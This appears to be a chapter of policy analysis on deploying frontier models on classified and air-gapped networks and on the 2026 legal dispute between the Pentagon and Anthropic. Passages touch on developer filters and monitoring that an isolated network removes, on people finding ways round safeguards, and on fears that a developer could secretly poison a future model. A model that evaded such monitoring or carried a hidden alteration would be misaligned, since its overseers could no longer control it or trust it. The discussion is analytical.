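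## What only a government can require: classified and air-gapped deployment

Government contracts bring a frontier developer little revenue, but some include requirements that ordinary customers don't impose. The strictest apply to classified information, which officials mark Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release could damage national security. An agency that wants to use a commercial model on such information has to run the model inside a classified network, cut off from the public internet. If the network has no connection to the developer's systems either, the deployment is air-gapped. The developer then gives the agency a copy of its model and may never learn how the agency uses it.

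Several developers have made the effort to deploy on classified or air-gapped networks for contracts that add very little to their revenue. A government that could get the same effort on its other conditions would have a great deal of leverage, so it matters why developers agree and what each side gives up.

### From clearance to installation

A company can't apply on its own for a facility clearance, the official finding that it may handle classified information. An agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company for a particular piece of work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns and runs the company, and its senior managers need clearances of their own. Anthropic's 18 months of vetting for Top Secret work were for this kind of clearance.

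The examination also covers foreign ownership, control or influence. The company declares foreign shareholders with 5% or more, foreign directors, and loans or income from abroad. If officials think a foreign investor could influence the company, they can require a remedy. The mildest is a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified work. Under a proxy agreement, one of the strictest, cleared American citizens vote the investor's shares. Frontier developers raise money all over the world, so those that want defence work have reason to be careful about which investors they accept.

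Engineers who work on the network need personal clearances, which normally only US citizens can get. That rules out many researchers at American AI companies. A developer can avoid some of this by leaving installation to a partner that has already qualified. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024.

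The computers need approval too. The Pentagon sorts cloud services by impact level, a measure of how much harm a leak or failure would do. It has dropped levels 1 and 3, which leaves four:

| Impact level | What the service may hold | Main demand on the host |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and low-sensitivity information | Ordinary commercial cloud with a federal security review |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personal records | Tighter controls and vetted American staff |
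| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | Separation from customers outside the federal government |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | A closed network run by cleared staff |

Top Secret systems fall outside this scale and follow the intelligence agencies' own rules. Claude's June 2025 approvals covered levels 4 and 5, so they did not extend to classified work. At every level, the last step is for an official to sign an authorisation to operate, accepting the remaining risk on the government's behalf.

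Even approval for unclassified use can run late. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It launched on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

Once the paperwork is complete, someone has to move the model's weights onto the network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one portable drive. Staff compare a digital fingerprint of the copied files with that of the originals, scan them for malicious code and load them. A drive that has been connected to a classified system normally has to stay there. Some sites use a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

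In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how new versions of Claude are tested. The Pentagon and the cloud company that hosts the model each test every new version before anyone uses it operationally. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only answers the department's questions and requests.

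Anthropic updates Claude by replacing it with a newly trained model, rather than patching it like an ordinary program, so the copying and testing start again with each version. An agency that skips a version to save effort falls further behind what commercial customers use.

### Isolated models since 2024

Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024. William Chappell, a technology chief at Microsoft, told Bloomberg that the company had spent 18 months on it, partly on overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. The model could read files that analysts gave it but could not learn from them or from the internet, so one analyst's secrets could not appear in another's answers. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, but at launch the agencies still had to test and accredit it. Microsoft ran the service, so OpenAI served these users only indirectly.

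Anthropic went further in adapting the model itself. It announced Claude Gov in June 2025, about three months after agencies began using it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models were built from those agencies' feedback, refuse less often when given classified material, and are better at handling the languages and cybersecurity data that matter to intelligence work. Anthropic said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

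Google sells an air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud, a set of servers that a customer can put in its own building and run indefinitely without contacting Google. US authorities have approved it for Secret and Top Secret work, and Google made Gemini available on it in August 2025. Foreign governments buy it too. The company that runs the German armed forces' computer systems chose it in 2025. An isolated system is attractive to a government that worries about Washington cutting off its AI, because if the US government ordered Google to stop serving foreigners, the systems already installed abroad would keep working, though their owners might get no new ones.

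In February 2026 Claude was still the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. By May the department had signed agreements with eight other companies for classified work, but only three of them, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, train frontier models. Most of the others supply chips or cloud services. Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon but not all of its classified work. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public-sector business, Teresa Carlson, promised in September to offer the company's Mythos and Opus models in classified settings. The August ruling also mentions news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos in April.

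### What a bank can ask for too

Some private companies also insist on isolation to protect their secrets. In December 2025, HSBC agreed to run the commercial models of Mistral, a French developer, on the bank's own systems. A bank can also demand background checks on the supplier's staff, inspect its offices, and set a penalty for leaks in the contract. Developers may be unable to see how commercial customers use their models, just as with military and intelligence customers. Amazon has promised business customers of Bedrock, its service for hosting other companies' models, that it will not pass their prompts to the developers.

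OpenAI and Anthropic rarely let private customers hold the weights of their best models, but governments have obtained copies on networks the developers can't access. This difference comes from what developers are willing to sell, so a large enough bank might get the same terms.

Four powers do belong only to the state. The most basic is the power to classify. A bank can call a document secret, but that binds only people who have agreed to keep it so or who know they are handling stolen property. An official who classifies a document binds everyone with authorised access to it. This power has limits that matter for AI. Under the executive order on classification, the information must be the government's own, or produced for it, or under its control. Buying access to Claude therefore does not let the Pentagon classify Anthropic's commercial weights. (Nuclear weapons design is an exception,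 since Congress made it secret whoever works it out.)

A government also decides which people and systems can handle its classified data. A private employer can check references and ask for a criminal record, but a government can also question an applicant's neighbours, search intelligence files and keep monitoring the person after granting a clearance. If HSBC inspects a data centre, other banks may ignore the result, but a developer needs government accreditation before any agency can put classified data on its system.

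Finally, the government can punish leaks, with up to ten years in prison under federal law for some disclosures of classified information. Stealing a company's trade secrets is also a federal crime with comparable penalties, but the company has to persuade prosecutors to act and mostly relies on suing for damages.

These powers make the government's approval hard to replace. Only Washington can grant an American clearance, whereas a developer that fails one bank's inspection can approach another bank.

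### Buyer and supplier at once

In classified work the government provides much of what a cloud company or customer would otherwise arrange. It owns the network and the data, grants staff their security clearances, and sometimes supplies the computer. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories. More often the machines belong to a cloud company. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract with a ceiling of $9 billion, which covers classified and unclassified services.

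A clearance gives the American government less leverage as a provider than its position as sole supplier might suggest, because a developer can do little with one except sell to the government and its contractors. The developer can't train a commercial model on Venado, and the data stay on the classified network when the contract ends. By contrast, the chips that South Korea lent to Motif left the company with a model it could offer to anyone. Since a clearance mainly provides access to the government as a customer, its value depends on how much the government expects to buy.

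For a year or more, the Pentagon let Claude onto its classified networks under Anthropic's usage policy, although it controlled the networks and the clearances throughout. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, which is for unclassified work, it demanded that Anthropic drop all usage restrictions. The Pentagon's control of classified networks did not prompt that demand or make Anthropic give in completely.

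The supplier's role does add some leverage through its timing. Suppose, with invented figures, that classified work would earn a developer 60, and that clearing staff and building a separate version would cost 45. Before it starts, the developer stands to gain 15, so it refuses any condition that costs more than that. Once it has spent the 45, which it can't recover, walking away would cost it the full 60, so the government can add a condition costing 50 and still expect it to agree. A bank that asked for a custom system could do the same, but the government's entry requirements are more demanding and less useful for other customers, so more of the developer's money is at stake.

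A developer that foresees this will want the conditions in writing before it starts. Even then, the contract may last only two years, while the clearances and the separate version are worth keeping for much longer.

### What the developer can no longer see or stop

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to behave well, it runs filters that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and it makes customers accept a usage policy. Isolation affects each of these differently. OpenAI has described a different arrangement for its own work with the Pentagon, in which it keeps more control:

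| | Claude, sold by Anthropic directly | Claude Gov on a classified network | OpenAI's Pentagon service, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live safeguards | Detect harmful use and can intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene | OpenAI runs and updates its own filters |
| Control after delivery | Anthropic can change or withdraw the model | Anthropic can't see prompts, change the model or shut it down | OpenAI controls access, with cleared staff involved |
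| Usage policy | Anthropic can cut off a customer who breaks it | A contract term with no technical backing | Limits tied to existing law and Pentagon policy |

A model keeps its trained behavior when it is installed on a classified or air-gapped network, because that behavior is stored in its weights. But the government can ask for different behavior. According to the court record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to get it a more suitable version. Anthropic planned the same kind of adjustment for Claude Gov, which is made to discuss classified material more readily.

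On an isolated network, the filters lose most of their purpose. Someone in the government could read the risk scores and act on them, but Anthropic can't, so it can't notice an official repeatedly asking for something the policy forbids. It also misses evidence developers normally use to improve their safeguards, such as new tricks for getting around them. In June 2026, Anthropic was able to fix the flaw in Fable's safeguards by adding a filter to its own service. On an isolated network, it would have had to ask the customer to install the filter, and the customer could have declined.

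Anthropic's remaining control was its usage policy, and the government version was already looser than the public one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to observe both limits and report any breach. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the military call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Michael presented this as a company seeking a role in military decisions. It also shows how little other control Anthropic had, because the arrangement would work only if the military chose to call.

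OpenAI's design suggests that a developer can still monitor classified use, since cleared staff and filters inside the secure cloud can watch for forbidden uses without the information leaving it. Tillipman thinks that such controls can stop a use as it happens, which contract wording can't. But she asks what would happen if OpenAI's filters blocked something that the contract's "any lawful use" term allowed. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models without policy constraints that might limit lawful military uses, and that instruction could cover filters as well as contract terms. A government that can choose between vendors will probably prefer the one whose filters interfere least.

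### What the government still can't control

Isolation prevents the developer from switching the model off in the middle of an operation, which is one of the threats that worry a military customer. Anthropic used this point in its defense, telling the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test the models before using them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models through a back door.

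It then relied on a different worry, that Anthropic might quietly alter a future model before handing it over. Testing reduces this risk but can't rule it out, because nobody can check a language model's response to every possible prompt. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of the judges, Neomi Rao, calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The government concedes that the same is true of other companies' models. An air gap can't prevent this kind of tampering, because the model is trained before it is delivered.

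The developer also controls the next version. An isolated model doesn't change, so it falls behind as competitors improve. A developer that refuses to supply a successor can't stop current operations, but within a year it might leave the government with a clearly inferior tool. This is slower than a kill switch and gives the government time to find another supplier.

Taking back the current version would be much harder. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. On an air-gapped network, the government wouldn't need those powers to keep the model running. Anthropic would have to go to court, and if it won, it would still have to take the department's word that staff had deleted the weights. A developer that puts its most valuable asset on someone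 else's network also relies on that network's security to prevent theft.

The appeals court may have weakened the developer's remaining protection, its contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical reading from a technology trade association, explains that the majority considered a supplier's conduct and treated its motives as irrelevant. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that a contractor would now count as a risk merely because it was willing and able to enforce limits that the department thought unreasonable. If the ruling survives Anthropic's request for a rehearing, a developer that can't enforce its policy technically may also be excluded for trying to enforce it by contract.

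### A small field and a slow replacement

The entry requirements that give the state its gatekeeping power also leave it with few suppliers. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported in February that the military had only two large language models on its classified networks, of which only Claude was a frontier model. A defence official said this was because Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which handles the largest share of the Pentagon's cloud work. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud and chips, while OpenAI was closest to Microsoft and xAI to Oracle. The company whose model best suited the existing cloud therefore had a head start, regardless of its terms.

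People familiar with the matter told Defense One that replacing Claude would take at least three months and perhaps a year or more. Staff would have to rearrange the data they fed to the model, work out again how to share information with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the new model behaved as expected. Suppose a model is worth $10 million a month to a department and a replacement takes six months to approve. By leaving, the department would lose $60 million in value, even before any difference in quality, so it should accept a term from the developer that costs it $50 million. If it already has a second model on the network, it can switch without the six-month wait, and the term is not worth accepting.

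Because the Pentagon had no ready alternative to Claude, it needed more than six months to move its classified work to other models. While excluding Anthropic, it also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a contradiction that Anthropic pointed out to the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it was a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". By September the military was using ChatGPT and Grok on Maven, and Michael said that users preferred the new ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Officials have an interest in saying so, but the department now has two working alternatives.

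Secure systems also make a model less useful. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription, because GenAI.mil, although it is unclassified, did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. If a model is less useful inside a protected network, an agency will pay less for it there, and the developer loses less by giving up the contract.

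### Does secret work make commercial models safer?

One hope is that a developer that has learned to vet staff and isolate its systems for the Pentagon will protect its commercial models in the same way. There are reasons to expect some of this. A cleared company must run a programme to spot insider threats and report suspicious approaches to its cleared employees, some of whom will also work on commercial models. Officials can also tell cleared staff about foreign hacking methods that they wouldn't describe to anyone else.

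The rules mostly protect the government's information, and companies can meet them without changing the rest of their business. Contractors that hold controlled unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, but only on the systems that handle or protect it. A company can build a small separate network for government work, which is usually cheaper than securing all its systems. A well-guarded copy of a model is safe on a classified network, but a thief can target a closely related model on the developer's commercial servers.

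Anthropic tightened its commercial security in May 2025, when it already had classified customers. It limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights and required two people to approve some kinds of access. It attributed the changes to its own safety policy, which called for stronger protection once a model might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Better evidence that classified work improves commercial security would be a developer that strengthened the protection of its commercial weights soon after its first classified contract and credited the contract. To identify such a case, outsiders would need to know much more about developers' security than companies now publish.

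Two senators evidently think existing contracts don't tell the Pentagon enough. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, that would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the department who can access their model weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still correct. They would also have to report the theft of weights within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days.

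Each of the four awards of July 2025 would qualify under the bill if officials measure a deal by its ceiling, but OpenAI's would fall far short if they count only the money committed. The bill would give the department its first regular view of security across a developer's whole company, going further than an impact level or an authorisation to operate. But the bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so officials who learned of a weakness would have no new power to make the developer fix it.

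## The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to promise not to limit any lawful military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, even though the Pentagon could cancel a contract and threaten legal penalties. The company then sued twice, and the cases made much of the negotiation public, including emails, threats and Anthropic's estimates of what the threats would cost it.

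### The limits Anthropic kept

In the autumn of 2025, while planning to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded the right for itself and its contractors to use the model "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding.

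That partial agreement is probably better evidence of a buyer's leverage than anything that followed. Hegseth first threatened a supply chain risk designation on 24 February 2026, after months of talks, so the company may well have made most of its concessions before then, when it had only the department's business to lose. Those concessions may have been easy to make, since Anthropic's military policy was already looser than its public one. But the company presumably wouldn't have dropped the restrictions if nobody had asked.

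A promise to use Claude lawfully would not have met Amodei's objections to autonomous weapons or surveillance. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, because it makes mistakes and a mistake with a weapon can kill people. He objected to surveillance because, he said, Congress had not written the law with AI in mind. American agencies can, for example, buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and no agency has enough analysts to piece together millions of them, but a model could. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more about Americans than the official using it had intended.

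The Pentagon thought that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add more. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they use it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled for the department, on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

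Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A customer and a seller who can't agree on terms would normally stop doing business at that point.

### The February deadline

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5pm on Friday 27 February to accept the department's term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

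The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

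Agencies outside the dispute complied within hours. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its platform for offering AI models to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. Someone at the State Department told colleagues "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons also stopped work that used it.

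The president's order roughly tripled the government business at stake, from $150 million a year tied to the Pentagon to the $500 million Anthropic had projected from all public-sector customers.

The two sides kept negotiating anyway. On 2 March Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote a four-page memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

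### What OpenAI, xAI and Google signed

xAI accepted the Pentagon's term for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Google signed in April, and The Information, a technology news site, reported some of the wording.

| | Anthropic's final position | OpenAI | Google, as reported | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Most uses allowed, two forbidden | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses |
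| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, in line with existing law | Not an intended use without proper human oversight | No special limit made public |
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Not an intended use without proper human oversight | No special limit made public |
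| Technical control | None on classified networks | Own filters, in a cloud OpenAI runs | Google must help adjust its filters if asked | None made public |

OpenAI presented its agreement as protecting much the same limits Anthropic wanted, but its wording on weapons depends on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. That policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets. A new secretary could loosen it, which would also loosen OpenAI's limit. Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay the same even if the policy changed.

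OpenAI's final wording on surveillance is closer to Anthropic's. Altman also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further agreement to use OpenAI's service. That may be the most useful restriction, because it covers the agencies most likely to collect Americans' data in bulk, and it is easy to tell whether they have signed such an agreement.

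OpenAI formally conceded more than Anthropic but may have kept more control in practice, because it runs filters on its own service and Anthropic had none it could use on a classified network. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal message to staff that leaked a few days later, though he had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. The best evidence against his claim would be a case in which the filters blocked a use that OpenAI had ruled out and the department accepted the result.

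Google reportedly has even less control, because it can't veto lawful government decisions and has to help change its safety settings when the government asks.

The Pentagon apparently objected to a company deciding what the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons meant. It can't have objected simply to the subjects, because it was willing to sign contracts that mention both. Anthropic also cared about who interpreted the limits, but took the opposite side, which helps explain how the two could be "very close" on wording in March and still fail to agree.

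The dates give little support to the idea that Anthropic's punishment frightened its rivals into signing. xAI agreed before the punishment, and Google signed a month after a judge blocked most of it. The idea is most plausible for OpenAI, but OpenAI was already negotiating and had reason to want a contract that its main competitor was about to lose. The simplest explanation is that these companies minded the term less than Anthropic did. Some of their staff minded it more than their employers did, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

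### The designation and the law of 2010

Hegseth acted under two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 2010 defence law (section 3252) | 2018 supply chain law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
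| What the Pentagon can protect | National security systems | Its purchases of information technology more broadly |
| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | Only the appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

Both laws require the secretary to state in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither lets him forbid a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon, as Hegseth did in a post on X. Hegseth never withdrew this ban, but the government's lawyers conceded that it had no basis in law, and according to Lawfare one of them told the judge in July that it was "no longer in case".

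On 26 March, 27 days after the posts, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked all the measures before her. On 27 August she ruled them unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to object beforehand.

Lin based much of her finding on retaliation on the government's own words. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the private talks had been polite, and the department had worked with Anthropic for two years under the same limits without recording any supply chain concerns. Michael also wrote the memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In Lin's view, officials were negotiating in private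 and expected a deal while Hegseth and the president made a public example of the company for criticising them.

Lin also held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in the 2010 law. Congress had been worried about hidden sabotage, such as malicious code in a component, not about a seller that argues openly over its contract. By then the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do that, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

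The department had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he didn't discuss any in his letters.

Lin did reject Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to give the order at all. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully and choose another supplier, MeriTalk reported.

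### The appeals court and the law of 2018

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the 2018 law. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes that law as rarely used and points out that the department could have ended the relationship gradually through ordinary procurement. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. In the order, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against court control of military technology during an active conflict.

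On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, Katsas gave three reasons for expecting trouble from Claude. First, Anthropic deliberately trains restrictions into the model. Second, these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Third, the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure that the model would do what it needed.

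Lin had looked at similar events and found them harmless. The refusals she examined were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had quickly helped to fix them. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation, but the company did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that it had no objection.

Differences between the two laws explain some of the disagreement. Katsas didn't need to show that Anthropic was an adversary, because the 2018 law covers "any person". It also covers someone who might "otherwise manipulate" how a product works, and that wording is easier to apply to a developer that trains its model to refuse requests. The 2018 law also lets a secretary delay notice when the need is urgent, and the majority thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

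The disagreement about motive is harder to explain, because Hegseth issued both designations at the same time and in the same dispute. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking in public, while the majority found that the department had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. They may both have been right about the measures in front of them, since Lin was judging the posts and the government-wide ban as well as a designation, and the posts and the ban contain most of the angry language.

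Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a company's readiness to enforce a limit could now make it a risk. At the hearing in May she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government, while the other two judges doubted that they could second-guess it. CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, agrees that the ruling widens the meaning of the term and leaves contractors unsure what might expose them. The majority answered that a department at war can't be expected to build its systems on a product whose maker may disagree about its use. That is a good reason to stop buying the product but a weaker one for invoking a sabotage law, since Anthropic had already offered to help the department leave.

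### What is in force in December 2026

| Measure | What it would stop | Position |
|---|---|---|
| President's order of 27 February | All federal agencies using Anthropic's products | Blocked since March, permanently since August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked, and the government no longer defends it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | Blocked since March, permanently since August |
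| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it | In force since March |

Anthropic can therefore sell to civilian agencies, and military contractors can use Claude for their other customers. If a contractor can't use Claude for Pentagon work, the exclusion under the 2018 law must be the reason.

On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. The government had appealed against Lin's March order, and both sides asked the appeals court in California to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

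### What the dispute cost Anthropic

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic after the February announcements, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told the court that this switch had cost the company more than $100 million in expected sales, and that the dispute had disrupted talks with financial firms worth about $180 million. Together, those sums exceed the $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, and neither the financial firms nor the Food and Drug Administration was involved in military AI.

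The company's larger forecast, several billion dollars in lost revenue in 2026, assumed that the measures would stand, but Lin stopped most of them after 27 days. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. That would be a much stronger claim, and testing it would require a breakdown by customer.

The government argued that Anthropic's rapid growth showed it had suffered no real stigma. Third-quarter sales were running at almost five times the February rate. Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth came while her order was protecting the company. Demand for AI was also rising everywhere, so total sales can't show what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute.

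By a rough estimate, the Pentagon's role as a customer accounted for a minority of the threatened loss. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, the $150 million in sales tied to the Pentagon is less than 8% of the loss. The true share would be somewhat higher, because a department that simply stopped using Claude would also end some sales through contractors, such as the copies in Palantir's Maven. Even if those sales were three times as large as the direct ones, the Pentagon's ordinary decision not to buy would account for less than a third of the forecast loss. The rest depended on the contractor ban, the order to other agencies and the damage to the company's reputation.

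The legal effect of the designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers told Lin that under the 2010 law, a contractor could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They said it could even use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told it not to.

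But companies often do more than the law requires. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and didn't know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That can make sense for a company that earns most of its money from the Pentagon, because it would otherwise have to keep Claude out of one part of its business and prove it, and a rival coding tool might be nearly as good.

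### What the dispute cost the Pentagon

By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude, but it missed its own 1 September deadline for the rest and was still moving classified work that month.

The Pentagon gained several suppliers that had accepted its terms. It would probably have wanted a second supplier anyway, but the dispute made it move faster, and it had to rebuild and retest systems during a military conflict.

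The rest of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered national security customers free help using it. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. According to news reports, NASA was already using the model, and so was the National Security Agency, part of the department that had excluded Anthropic. GSA, which had cut off Claude within hours in February, expanded its agreement with the company in October.

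These purchases are evidence that a developer can also have leverage over a government. Officials who wanted the best tool for defending computer systems had to get it from a company the president had promised never to deal with again. Lin doubted that the government feared sabotage, partly because of the talks about Mythos, Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, and Michael's "very close" email.

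### Why the threat failed

Hegseth threatened a penalty worth many times the contract, but Anthropic still didn't change its position. The company may have valued the two limits, which it saw as part of its founding purpose, more than several billion dollars.

Anthropic may also have expected to win in court, in which case it faced a few weeks of disruption rather than a permanent loss. A ban that a judge suspends after four weeks does serious harm to a company with anxious customers, but the loss is a small fraction of the headline figure. The exclusion under the 2018 law has lasted much longer, and Anthropic could not have been sure in February that it would lose its challenge to that exclusion.

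A threat also works only if giving in removes it, and Anthropic had reason to doubt that it would. The president issued his order before the deadline passed. The government later told Lin it worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this to mean that the company couldn't have avoided the measures by accepting the term on 27 February. Hegseth had said the opposite in the meeting, and officials might well have dropped the matter if Amodei had signed. But a government weakens its bargaining position when its punishment doesn't depend on whether the company meets its demand.

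The risk to the next company that refuses a Pentagon term now depends on the D.C. Circuit. If the September ruling stands, the department can respond to a refusal by excluding the developer from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. That is a bigger threat than cancelling one contract, especially for a developer that sells a great deal through defence companies. If the full court reverses the ruling, the department will be left with the power to buy from someone else, which both Lin and Anthropic always accepted it had.

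## Which safety conditions each role can enforce

A government that could buy AI services elsewhere, or that has chips to lend, can use that leverage to ask developers for safety measures. A developer's promise to take them is worth little unless the government can tell when the developer breaks it and still has something to withhold. Testing before release is a good condition to compare across the two roles, because governments already do a lot of testing and developers mostly dislike the part that could delay them.

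Suppose a government asks a developer to give government evaluators each new model 30 days before release. It also asks that the evaluators be able to postpone the release for another 30 days if they find a serious danger, so that the developer can fix it. Early access is a small burden, since the developer's own staff are usually still testing the model then, but the right to postpone could seriously burden the developer.

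### A right to delay, in return for a contract

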